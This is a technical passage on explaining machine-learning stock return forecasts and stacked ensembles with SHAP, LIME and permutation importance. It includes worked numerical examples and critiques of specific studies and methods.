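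For the other check, they added five placebo predictors, simulated to behave like real characteristics but with no connection to future returns. The placebos ranked among the least important predictors. This is good evidence that the models did not rely heavily on pure noise, which is a danger when importance is calculated from training data. It is weaker evidence about real predictors that became well known by chance, because, unlike the placebos, those predictors looked useful in historical data.

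Later studies with SHAP have similar results. *Significance of predictors* (2026), published in *Annals of Operations Research*, re-examined 166 characteristics that earlier research had linked to returns. Momentum and trading-based predictors had the most predictive power, and ensembles and deep learning models generalised best across different measures of return. However, the most important predictors can depend on how returns are measured. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) cites work by Wang on neural networks, in which momentum and trading predictors contributed most to forecasts of abnormal returns (returns minus what a standard risk model would predict), while investor sentiment contributed most to forecasts of excess returns.

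In a model of Chinese shares with 13 predictors, *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (2026) attributes 58.2 percent of the total to behavioural predictors, 16.4 percent to size, 14.7 percent to company fundamentals and 10.7 percent to valuation. The behavioural figure depends on how the predictors are grouped. Turnover, which counts as behavioural, may reflect investors' attention, but it also measures how easily a share can be traded. Moving it to a liquidity group would change the behavioural figure without changing the model.

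Demirbaga and Xu's study is more ambitious and much harder to trust. It uses 209 characteristics of US stocks from 1957 to 2022, four types of model, and both LIME and SHAP. In the best model, a set of boosted trees, the leading predictors by average absolute SHAP value are the maximum recent return, the share price relative to its 52-week high, and 12-month momentum. A single decision tree has the same top three in a different order. In the two weaker models, a neural network and a method that averages the returns of similar stocks, short interest, company age and revenue growth are near the top. Demirbaga and Xu conclude that past prices matter most, because the models that rely on them are more accurate.

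The accuracy reported for the boosted trees is doubtful. Their out-of-sample R² is 0.761, or 76.1 percent, compared with 0.40 percent for the best model of Gu and colleagues. If monthly returns have a typical size of 15 percent, the forecasts would have a typical size of 13 percent, and unexpected news would explain less than a quarter of the variation in returns. The portfolio results also cast doubt on the figure. A portfolio that buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest has a Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility) of 1.57, lower than the 2.45 that Gu and colleagues report for an equally weighted portfolio of the same kind built from much less accurate forecasts.

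Leakage is the most likely explanation. The study splits its data 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, but doesn't specify whether the split is chronological. A random split would let the models train on other stocks from the same months they are tested on. Misaligned dates could have a similar effect, especially if the maximum return came from the month the model was supposed to forecast.

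Demirbaga and Xu also report that SHAP improved their models. They used it to choose 20 predictors, optimised the weights on those predictors, and saw the R² of the boosted trees rise from 0.796 after ordinary tuning to 0.815. The comparison has no control with the same optimisation but 20 predictors chosen another way, so the gain could come from the additional tuning.

### Whether the models are black boxes

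Gu and colleagues write that calling machine-learning models black boxes is "in some sense a misnomer", because anyone with the model can inspect it. They are right about access, since a neural network is a known formula and its owner can compute the forecast for any stock, real or hypothetical, as often as necessary. The curves for size and volatility came from this kind of inspection.

The evidence is less convincing that people can understand these models as a whole. The 94 characteristics used by Gu and colleagues form 4,371 pairs and 134,044 groups of three, any of which could interact. Gu and colleagues plot only a handful of pairs, acknowledge that the number of possible interactions makes them difficult to explore, and describe their aim in interpreting the models as modest. A person can verify any particular statement about such a model but can't read through the model and find everything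 worth knowing. Gu and colleagues also stress that the forecasts are only measurements and do not identify why returns differ, so even a complete description of the model would leave that question open.

A ranking led by momentum, liquidity and volatility is only weak confirmation of a model, because the research that linked these predictors to returns over decades also supplied the list of predictors. A model trained on characteristics that worked in past data will probably find them useful in much the same data. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this selection matters by building strategies from a broad universe of accounting signals instead of a curated list. The strategies still made money in data not used for training, but considerably less than those in earlier studies that used curated signals.

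Importance scores also don't measure how well a model forecasts. Rescaled scores always sum to one, even for a model with no skill. If someone reversed the sign of every forecast from Model B, the squared derivatives and average absolute SHAP values would stay the same, even though an investor following the new forecasts would sell every stock they would have bought using the original ones.

Demirbaga and Xu's neural network has an R² of -47.4 percent before tuning, and it forecasts a return of 1.09 for Colgate-Palmolive in one month. If the units match those of the other models, that is a gain of 109 percent. LIME still produces an orderly explanation of the forecast, with dividend initiations, revenue surprises and research spending among the leading predictors. An investor could see a warning in the negative R² and the size of the forecast, but not in this list of predictors.

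## Attributing a stack's forecast to its inputs

The difficulty of attributing a stack's forecast to momentum, volatility and the other predictors depends mostly on the meta-learner. If the meta-learner is linear, its weights and the base models' attributions are enough to calculate each predictor's contribution. They are not enough if it is nonlinear, and each practical method then sacrifices speed, accuracy or the link to the original predictors.

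### Linear meta-learners

Because Shapley values are linear, a predictor's value in the stack is the weighted sum of its values in the base models:

φ(p) = Σ w(k) × φ(p, k)

Here w(k) is the meta-learner's weight on base model k, and φ(p, k) is the Shapley value of predictor p in that model. An intercept in the meta-learner changes nothing, because it moves the forecast and the baseline by the same amount. For the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5, a baseline of m = v = 0 and equal weights, the values are:

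| | Momentum | Volatility | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | -0.1 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stack | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Both models respond to volatility, but in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel in the total. An investor who saw only the last row might conclude that volatility hardly matters for this stock. The total is positive if Model A's weight is below two-thirds and negative if it is above. Anyone who calculates the total this way already has the separate values and can report them beside it.

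In the preprint *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) note that the linearity of Shapley values applies to linear meta-learners as well as to bagged and boosted models. This saves computing time in practice. TreeSHAP can explain the boosted trees and a simple formula can explain the regressions, so only the other base models need slower methods.

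When a stack forecasts a probability, such as the chance that a stock will rise, with a logistic regression as its meta-learner, the weighted sum explains the log-odds and not the probability. This is because logistic regression is linear only in the log-odds. The base models' attributions must also be in the units that the meta-learner receives. *ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) uses a logistic meta-learner to combine four tree ensembles that detect fraud and irregular purchases. It presents its SHAP values as contributions to the predicted probability but does not specify how it combined the two layers' attributions. A plain weighted sum of the base models' values would not add up to that probability.

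### A meta-learner that picks the larger forecast

Now suppose the meta-learner outputs the larger of the two forecasts. This would be a bad rule in practice because it favours overestimates, but it is about the simplest nonlinear meta-learner possible. Some real methods also choose between models. *Metabags bagged meta decision trees for regression* describes MetaBags, which trains many decision trees that each select one base model for each case, then combines their selections.

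For the stock in the example, the stack forecasts 0.8 percent, the same as Model B. Its Shapley values depend on what it would forecast if only some of the signals were known:

| Known signals | Model A | Model B | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Momentum only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Volatility only | -0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If momentum becomes known first, it adds 0.6 and volatility then adds 0.2. If volatility becomes known first, it adds nothing and momentum then adds 0.8. The averages over the two orders are 0.7 for momentum and 0.1 for volatility, whereas Model B's own values are 0.6 and 0.2.

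The difference comes from the row with momentum only, where Model A has the larger forecast. Explaining only the winning model would double the contribution of volatility. The total would still be 0.8, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

Model B is the right model to examine for finding how a small change in volatility would affect the stack's forecast. At m = 1, Model B's forecast is larger than Model A's whenever v is above 0.2, so a small change in volatility from 0.5 affects the stack and Model B equally. The effects differ if volatility falls below 0.2. If it fell to 0, Model B's forecast would drop to 0.4, but the stack would switch to Model A and its forecast would drop only to 0.6.

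### Explaining the meta-learner alone

One common method treats the base forecasts as the inputs and divides the final forecast among them. With the larger-forecast rule, Model A alone would produce 0.5, Model B alone 0.8, and both together 0.8, so Model A gets 0.25 and Model B gets 0.55. The method needs only the meta-learner and a table of base forecasts. It takes little compute because five base models form 32 groups, and a computer can evaluate all of them exactly.

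Applying SHAP to the meta-learner attributes a stack's forecast to the base models rather than to the original predictors. In *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026), five neural networks classify heart scans, and each passes two class probabilities to the second layer. SHAP divides the final output among these ten numbers. Heat maps mark the parts of the scan that most affected each network, but they are not combined with the SHAP values. *Stacking-based heterogeneous genetic programming for interpretable credit risk evaluation* also uses SHAP to show the contribution of each base classifier. In a return stack whose meta-learner receives only the base forecasts, this method gives a volatile stock and a weak-momentum stock the same explanation if their base forecasts are identical.

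Attributing a stack's forecast to its base models can still reveal odd behaviour in the second layer. Chen and colleagues used US health survey data to train five neural networks to predict deaths, then compared three meta-learners for combining them. A logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. Boosted trees performed better, but they lowered the final prediction when one of those two networks gave a high prediction. Attributing the final prediction to the original predictors would have hidden this reversal.

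### Treating the whole stack as one function

The most direct way to attribute the forecast to predictors is to treat the whole stack as one program, which takes the predictors, runs every base model and the meta-learner, and returns one number. A general method such as Kernel SHAP or random sampling can then explain that program. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, did this for a stack that estimates whether borrowers will default, which combines four sets of boosted trees and a neural network through a small neural meta-learner. They explained 100 loan applications, using 200 rows of training data to replace the inputs that the method leaves out. They insist on explaining the whole stack because attributions from one base model would describe a model that does not make the decision.

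With enough samples, this method approaches the exact Shapley values for any meta-learner, but it is slow. One random order of the loan stack's 17 inputs produces 18 groups, and filling in each group from 200 rows takes about 3,600 stack forecasts per applicant. For the 94 stock characteristics that Gu and colleagues use, one order takes 19,000 forecasts per stock, or 57 million for 3,000 stocks. Every forecast runs all the base models, and a stable estimate requires many orders.

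The user must also decide where the function begins. Pratama and Tseng start after the data preparation, which turned 11 predictors into 17 columns, three of them for home ownership. When the explainer mixes an applicant's columns with those of a background row, it can create an applicant who both rents and owns the same home. Starting from the original 11 predictors would avoid this and give home ownership a single value. Similarly, in a return forecast, momentum gets one attribution instead of nine if the function begins before the program multiplies each characteristic by the eight economic series of Gu and colleagues.

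Pratama and Tseng also warn that the signs of the attributions are unstable. Income's attribution had its more common sign for only 53 percent of applicants, which they compare to a coin flip. But mixed signs do not show that an explanation is unreliable. In Model A, higher volatility always lowers the forecast, yet volatility's attribution of −0.2v is positive for the half of stocks with below-average volatility. Any predictor spread evenly around its baseline would score about 50 percent, even in a stable linear model.

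### Propagating attributions through the layers

A faster method explains each layer separately and then joins the results. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in the final version of *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, call it G-DeepSHAP. For a stack with two layers and a single baseline stock, the rule is

φ(p) = Σ φ(p, k) × c(k) / Δ(k)

The sum runs over the base models. Δ(k) is the difference between model k's forecasts for the stock and for the baseline, and c(k) is model k's credit in an explanation of the meta-learner alone. The ratio c(k)/Δ(k) converts changes in model k's forecast into changes in the final forecast. To use a background sample instead of one baseline, the method repeats the calculation for each background stock and averages the results. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions.

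With the larger-forecast rule, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for Model A and 0.55/0.8 = 0.6875 for Model B. The attributions are:

Momentum: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.6875 × 0.6 = 0.7125

Volatility: 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.6875 × 0.2 = 0.0875

These are close to the exact values of 0.7 and 0.1, and they also add up to 0.8. The sum always equals the change in the final forecast, because model k's attributions add up to Δ(k), rescaling makes them add up to c(k), and the credits c(k) add up to that change.

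The error arises because the rule applies one ratio to everything that moves a base forecast. In the real stack, momentum alone raises Model B's forecast to 0.4 without changing the output, because Model A's forecast is larger. The example also illustrates a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their method can give different attributions to two programs that produce the same forecast for every stock if only one of them has layers.

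For a linear meta-learner, the ratio equals the model's weight, so the rule reproduces the weighted sum unless a base model's forecast equals its baseline. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, which the method sets to zero. For example, in a stack with equal weights, Model B forecasts 0 for a stock with m = 1 and v = −0.5. This equals its baseline forecast because the positive effect of momentum and the negative effect of volatility cancel. The correct attributions for the stack are 0.4 for momentum and −0.05 for volatility, but the rule drops Model B and gives 0.3 and 0.05, with the wrong sign for volatility.

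With many baselines, the difference is rarely exactly zero, but a difference close to zero can cause larger errors if the meta-learner is a tree. Suppose that, in percent a month, momentum adds 0.2 to a base forecast and volatility subtracts 0.199, and that the net change of 0.001 crosses a split that adds 0.1 to the final forecast. The ratio of the final change to the base change is 100, so the rule attributes 20 to momentum and −19.9 to volatility. If the base model is linear, the exact values are 0.1 and 0. Averaging over other baselines reduces the error but does not remove it.

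Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chain of lenders' models, built from data on home-equity credit. A fraud model with three predictors and a credit model with nine each produced a score. A bank's boosted-tree model then combined the two scores with ten other predictors. In an explanation of the bank's model alone, the two scores were among the most important inputs. Propagation attributed their influence to facts about the applicants, mainly the age of their oldest account and the time since they last missed a payment.

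To check G-DeepSHAP's attributions, Chen and colleagues replaced the five predictors it ranked highest and measured how much the output changed. G-DeepSHAP was competitive with Kernel SHAP and random sampling, and several orders of magnitude faster. This test can confirm that the leading predictors matter, but it does not measure how far the attributions are from the exact Shapley values. The importance assigned to the fraud and credit scores may also be too high. According to the preprint, the bank's model was trained on scores for the same applicants whose outcomes had been used to train the fraud and credit models, instead of on held-out forecasts.

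Apart from speed, the method's main advantage is that the companies do not have to share their models. The bank can send each score's credit to the company that produced the score, and that company can divide the credit among its own predictors. A fund that buys return forecasts from a data vendor could use the same arrangement. Chen and colleagues recommend G-DeepSHAP for finding faults and suggesting hypotheses. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest that an exact method run to completion or an interpretable model may be more appropriate.

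### Baselines and inputs that do not match

Both the weighted sum and propagation require every base model to use the same baseline. Suppose that one team explains Model A against the median stock, with m = v = 0, and another explains Model B against a typical low-volatility stock, with m = 0 and v = −0.5. Model B's values are then 0.4 and 0.4. Each team's explanation is correct, but their average is not a correct explanation of the stack against either baseline:

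| Baseline | Momentum | Volatility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median stock for both models | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Low-volatility stock for both models | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Median for A, low-volatility for B | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The mixed explanation gives volatility three times the contribution it has in the first row, yet its total still matches the forecast exactly. A matching total therefore does not show that the baselines agree.

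Software can cause the same problem even when nobody chooses different baselines. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that methods based on the Shapley value use the training data in different ways. A mixed stack may need TreeSHAP for the trees and another method for the neural network. G-DeepSHAP avoids the problem by using the version of TreeSHAP that compares a case with specified baseline rows.

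Base models often receive different predictors. The weighted sum still works because a predictor has a Shapley value of zero in any model that does not use it. But the result depends on which models receive which predictors. In an ensemble like Li's, where each model trains on a random half of the predictors, a predictor's total partly reflects how many models received it. If two models use the same predictor in different forms, such as momentum as a rank and as a raw return, the calculation must change both forms together.

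Some meta-learners also receive the original predictors, which can then affect the forecast in several ways. For example, a meta-learner might trust Model B more when volatility is high:

(1 − v)A + vB, for stocks with v between 0 and 1

At v = 0.5, the two weights are equal and the forecast is 0.65, as in the simple average. But the Shapley values are now 0.65 for momentum and 0 for volatility, instead of 0.6 and 0.05. Using this stock's weights in the formula for linear stacks would ignore that volatility also sets the weights. Propagation separates volatility's contribution into −0.075 through Model A, 0.05 through Model B and 0.075 directly. These add up to 0.05, while the exact Shapley value is 0, so the breakdown is informative but approximate.

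### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the stack's forecasts to explain the stack. Unlike a readable model that replaces the stack, a surrogate leaves the stack to make the forecasts. Fitting one requires only the predictors and one stack forecast for each row of data, so it works even if the user cannot inspect either layer.

The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of the variation in the stack's forecasts that the surrogate reproduces. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since a surrogate could predict returns as well as the stack does and still describe the stack badly. A surrogate with high fidelity can also explain the forecast for a single stock badly. With equal weights, the stack in the example is 0.5m − 0.1v + 0.4mv. If momentum (m) and volatility (v) are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear surrogate is 0.5m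 − 0.1v, with a fidelity of 83 percent. For the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5, the surrogate forecasts 0.45 percent instead of the stack's 0.65 percent, and it gives volatility a contribution of −0.05, while the stack's own Shapley value for volatility is 0.05.

LIME fits a separate surrogate near each stock, which helps with interactions but causes a problem where a stack switches between models. Under the larger-forecast rule with m = 1, the stack switches from Model A to Model B as volatility v rises past 0.2, and the slope with respect to v changes from −0.2 to 0.8. A surrogate fitted to a narrow, symmetric neighbourhood around the switch has a slope of 0.3, which matches neither model's slope.

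Pratama and Tseng compared LIME with SHAP on their loan stack. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the correlation between their rankings of those eight was weak (Kendall's τ of 0.43) and not statistically significant. LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Some of the disagreement may come from the different samples, because Pratama and Tseng explained 100 applications with SHAP and 50 with LIME. When they applied SHAP to each base model, the models agreed much better with one another, and pairs of models shared an average of 8.6 of their top ten inputs. In this stack, the choice of explanation method affected the ranking more than the choice of base model.

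The system then rescaled the SHAP and LIME scores to a common range and averaged them. Pratama and Tseng concluded that this average is not a consensus when the two methods rank the inputs differently. The averaged scores also no longer add up to the stack's output, so they lose one of the main advantages of Shapley values. A small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, turned the leading scores into a written explanation. In the one case Pratama and Tseng audited, the explanation named age, income and the purpose of the loan as reasons for high risk, although all three scores were negative. It left out the size of the loan, which had by far the largest score. A single case with one small model cannot establish how often such errors occur, but the three statements were easy to check automatically against the signs of the scores.

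### XStacking

*XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025) uses attributions inside the stack instead of calculating them afterwards. It trains the base models, computes each model's Shapley values for every case, and gives those values to the meta-learner as inputs. With k base models and d predictors, the meta-learner receives k × d inputs instead of k.

In the example, this gives the meta-learner four inputs: 0.6 and −0.1 from Model A, and 0.6 and 0.2 from Model B. It can still recover each model's forecast by adding up that model's values. It also has information that an ordinary meta-learner lacks, so it can distinguish the two stocks that share base forecasts of −0.2 from Model A and 0 from Model B. The stock with m = 0 and v = 1 has the inputs 0, −0.2, 0 and 0, and the stock with m = v = −0.5 has the inputs −0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1.

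Garouani and colleagues tested XStacking on 29 datasets, with decision trees, linear models and neural networks as base models. They compared it with ordinary stacking, using either a support vector machine or boosted trees as the meta-learner. XStacking was at least as accurate as ordinary stacking on 16 of the 17 classification datasets with the support vector machine, and on 14 with boosted trees. It also beat ordinary stacking on 11 of the 12 regression datasets with the support vector machine. On one of those 11, a dataset on computer activity, the mean squared error fell from 22.4 to 11.3.

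None of this is evidence about return forecasts, because the datasets that Garouani and colleagues name do not concern returns, and they leave time series to future work. Their comparison also does not show that Shapley values caused the gain, because giving an ordinary meta-learner the original predictors would also add information. In a return stack, five base models and 94 characteristics would give the meta-learner 470 noisy inputs instead of five, so it could overfit as the regression on 920 inputs did. The published algorithm computes Shapley values on the same data that trained the base models, although the accompanying text mentions cross-validation. A return stack would need values from models trained only on earlier months.

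Garouani and colleagues overstate when they call the design inherently explainable. The meta-learner can still be a large set of boosted trees, and its inputs are harder to interpret than they look. Model B's Shapley value for volatility is 0.4mv, which changes with momentum, so credit for that input is partly credit for momentum. A correct attribution to the original predictors would still have to treat the whole stack as one function.

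### Credit for a model's accuracy

The credits of 0.25 and 0.55 for Models A and B divide a forecast between them. They do not measure whether either model made the forecast more accurate. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, developed a measure of that contribution for ensembles that weight all models equally. Its simpler version removes one model and records how much the ensemble's accuracy falls. For a point forecast, the credit of model i is

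φ(i) = (error of the ensemble without i)² − (error of the full ensemble)²

The other version averages the effect of adding the model to every possible group of the other models, using Shapley weights. It leaves out the empty group because an ensemble with no models makes no forecast to score. Both versions require little computation when the ensemble weights its models equally, but a stack with estimated weights would need a new meta-learner for every group.

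A model can receive more credit than more accurate models in the same ensemble. Suppose an ensemble averages three models whose errors are 1, 1 and −2, and a model's credit is the increase in squared error when it is removed. The errors cancel, so the ensemble's forecast is correct. Removing the least accurate model leaves an error of 1, so its credit is 1. Removing either of the others leaves an error of −0.5, so each has a credit of 0.25. Kim and colleagues show that a model's expected credit is higher when it is accurate, when its errors offset those of the other models, and when the other models' errors resemble one another.

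This pattern appeared in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts made in late November 2021. Of three models compared on their four-week-ahead forecasts, the one with the worst score was the most important to the ensemble. It scored 123.4, where lower is better, and the other two scored 20.4 and 38.5. Most of the models in the ensemble forecast too few deaths, and this one forecast too many.

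Such credit is much harder to measure for return forecasts, because news causes most of the error. In the example, removing Model A moves the average forecast from 0.65 to 0.8 percent. If 0.65 percent is the true expected return, Model A's expected credit is 0.15², or 0.0225. But if the unexpected part of a monthly return is typically 15 percent, the credit in a single month varies by about 2 × 15 × 0.15 = 4.5, which is 200 times the expected credit. Reducing the standard error to the size of the expected credit would take 200², or 40,000, independent observations of similar stocks, and the returns of different stocks in the same month are not independent.

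## Correlated predictors and how credit is divided

Many return predictors measure nearly the same thing. The 207 characteristics that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use include eleven kinds of momentum, among them a stock's return over the past six months, its return over the past twelve and its price relative to its 52-week high. They also include three counts of days without trades and three measures of idiosyncratic risk, the part of a stock's volatility that broad market movements do not explain. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, point out that this overlap makes correlation between predictors a particular concern in finance. When two predictors carry the same information, the same forecast from the same model can have two different explanations, each correct by its own definition.

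### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

The two explanations come from different ways of filling in the unknown predictors. The interventional Shapley value draws them from background data without regard to the known ones. The conditional Shapley value, also called observational, fills them in with values typical of stocks that share the known ones. Let Q be the group of known predictors, x(Q) their values for the stock, and X(R) the remaining predictors, which vary at random. The expected forecast ξ(Q) is then

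Interventional: ξ(Q) = E[ f(x(Q), X(R)) ]

Conditional: ξ(Q) = E[ f(x(Q), X(R)) | X(Q) = x(Q) ]

Suppose that x1 is a stock's twelve-month momentum and x2 its six-month momentum. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The model's forecast, in percent a month, is f = x1, so the model never uses x2. For a stock with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the expected forecasts are:

| Known predictors | Interventional | Conditional |
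|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional and conditional methods differ only when x2 alone is known. Under the interventional method, x1 adds 1 in either order, so the Shapley values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Under the conditional method, x2 adds 0.9 if it becomes known first, because x1 averages 0.9 among stocks with x2 = 1, and nothing if it becomes known second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.45, and the remaining 0.55 goes to x1. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) derive a general formula for linear models with normally distributed predictors that gives the same numbers.

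The split can be more uneven. For a stock with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, the conditional values are 0.05 for x1 and 0.45 for x2, so x2 gets nine times as much credit as x1 even though the model does not use x2.

Correlation also changes the conditional values of predictors that the model does use. Model A from the running example, 0.6m − 0.2v, has interventional values of 0.6 for momentum and −0.1 for volatility when m = 1 and v = 0.5. Suppose that volatile stocks tend to have weak momentum, and that each signal's average, given the other, is −0.5 times the other's value. The conditional values are then 0.725 for momentum and −0.225 for volatility. Volatility's negative credit more than doubles because high volatility also suggests weak momentum.

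### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that the predictors are independent. Later researchers disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation was the mistake.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend the conditional definition in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. In their view, the worth of a group of predictors is the best estimate of the model's output given only those predictors' values, and the conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. They modified Kernel SHAP to account for dependence and tested it on simulated data. With three equally correlated predictors and a linear model, the original Kernel SHAP did worse than all their versions once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test,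 with ten skewed predictors and boosted trees, the average error was 1.182 for the original method, 1.181 for TreeSHAP, which captures some of the dependence through the trees' splits, and 0.199 for the best of their versions.

These errors are distances from the exact conditional values, so the tests show that ordinary SHAP software estimates them badly. The tests cannot show that conditional values are the right explanation.

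Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an explanation of a program's output should depend on what happens when someone sets the program's inputs, because only the inputs cause the output. They distinguish a real characteristic, such as a company's six-month return, from the number that someone enters into the program. Six-month and twelve-month returns move together in the market, but a user can change one input and leave the other alone. Statisticians call such a change an intervention, so the method is called interventional.

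Janzing and colleagues use an example much like f = x1 to show that the conditional method credits an irrelevant input. The method still formally satisfies the missingness property, under which a predictor that never changes the forecast gets zero credit, because learning x2 changes the *expected* forecast from 0 to 0.9 even though x2 never enters the calculation. The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values therefore does not prevent an unused predictor from getting credit. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation in SHAP was already right, and that work like that of Aas and colleagues makes it worse.

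*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional explanations depends on their purpose. An interventional explanation is true to the model because it credits only the inputs that the model uses, while a conditional explanation is true to the data because it spreads credit over all inputs that carry the relevant information. The paper reports one experiment in favour of each.

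For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their average values, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the interventional method measures the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed. It still matters to anyone who wants to know which inputs to change.

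The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one predictor from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, because it also credited genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated gene. But the interventional method did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated predictors. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

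The interventional value is the better choice for a fund that wants to check what its stack does. A conditional explanation could show six-month momentum driving a forecast even when no base model receives that predictor. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use the interventional value because they aim to interpret the fitted models behind the forecasts.

The conditional method can also reveal when a model depends indirectly on a predictor it was not given. Chen, Janizek and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts deaths, and the method still credited body mass index because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs. A fund that deliberately leaves out company size could use the method to check whether its forecasts still vary with size through other predictors, although a simple correlation between size and the forecasts would also show this.

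A third method, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), separates a predictor's direct effect on the forecast from its indirect effect through other predictors. It requires knowing which predictors influence which. That is hard to specify for two measures of momentum, because they summarize overlapping stretches of the same price history and neither causes the other.

### Inputs that no real stock has

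To find the contribution of x1 = 1, the interventional method pairs that value with x2 values from randomly chosen stocks. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, about 36 percent of these pairs have an x2 more than three standard deviations from its average among real stocks with x1 = 1, compared with 0.3 percent of those real stocks.

Such pairs do no harm in a linear model, where each predictor's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. They can do harm in trees and neural networks, because the training data don't constrain those models' forecasts for combinations that never occur. Suppose a network forecasts x1, as before, but adds 5 whenever x1 exceeds x2 by more than 2. Only about four real stocks in a million meet this condition, so the network's forecasts for real stocks are practically the same as those of f = x1. But the interventional values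 for the stock with x1 = x2 = 1 change from 1 and 0 to 1.39 and −0.39. The negative value for x2 comes entirely from artificial stocks, so although it describes the network correctly, an investor can learn almost nothing from it about the network's forecasts for real companies.

The conditional method avoids these combinations, but it needs an estimate of how the unknown predictors behave given every possible group of known ones. Aas and colleagues tried four ways to estimate this:

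- Assume that the predictors follow a joint normal distribution.
- Keep each predictor's own distribution and assume a normal pattern of dependence between them, known as a Gaussian copula.
- Use the training data directly, with more weight on rows that resemble the case on the known predictors.
- Weight the training rows when up to three predictors are known, and use one of the two normal models when more are known.

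Weighting the rows works well with few known predictors. With many, hardly any row resembles the case being explained on all of them, so the combined method did best on the ten skewed predictors. The Gaussian copula cannot represent a tendency for predictors to reach extreme values together, which matters in markets. Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) note this limitation in *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, and instead build the joint distribution from many two-variable pieces, which is more flexible but slower.

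A conditional explanation of a return forecast based on the 94 characteristics of Gu and colleagues would thus depend on a second statistical model, which describes the predictors. Researchers would also have to test this model, and an error in it would change the attributions without changing any forecast.

### Substitution between predictors

Importance measures that remove a predictor have a related problem. Take an equal-weight stack of two base models, one of which forecasts x1 and the other x2, so that the final forecast is (x1 + x2)/2. Suppose that this is also the true expected return and that the correlation is still 0.9. The share of the stack's R² that disappears depends on how one removes a predictor:

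| Percentage of R² lost | x1 | x2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero, stack unchanged | 26 | 26 | 100 |
| Shuffled, stack unchanged | 53 | 53 | 200 |
| Removed, stack retrained | 5 | 5 | 100 |

If someone removes x1 and retrains the stack, x2 replaces nearly all of x1's contribution to the forecast, and the reverse is also true. Each predictor therefore looks almost useless, but a researcher who dropped both on this evidence would lose the whole forecast. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) calls this the substitution effect. *A Random Forest approach to detect and identify Unlawful Insider Trading* (2024) explains that the effect also lowers permutation importance, because a model can still get the information from the unshuffled predictor.

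The effect grows with the number of substitutes. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) gives a formula for c normally distributed predictors that all have the same correlation ρ with one another and the same covariance τ with the outcome. The permutation importance of each is

2 × [ τ / (1 − ρ + cρ) ]²

A single predictor scores 2τ². Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list eleven momentum measures. With eleven predictors and a correlation of 0.9, the denominator is 10 and each predictor scores a hundredth of 2τ². The real measures are less uniform, but the formula shows how a strong signal could fall to the bottom of a ranking because the data contain many versions of it.

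High permutation scores are not reliable either, since shuffling also creates stocks with unrealistic combinations of predictor values. *MDA for random forests* (2021) splits the score into three components, one of which does not measure importance. In a worked example with interactions, that component of one predictor's score is larger than the other two combined once that predictor's correlation with another exceeds about 0.71.

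Stacks are especially prone to substitution. Different base models can rely on different versions of the same signal, and their forecasts are correlated because they all estimate the same return. If a fund tests a base model by removing it and refitting the meta-learner, a good model can seem unnecessary because another one makes similar forecasts.

### SHAP and ablation in China's A-share market

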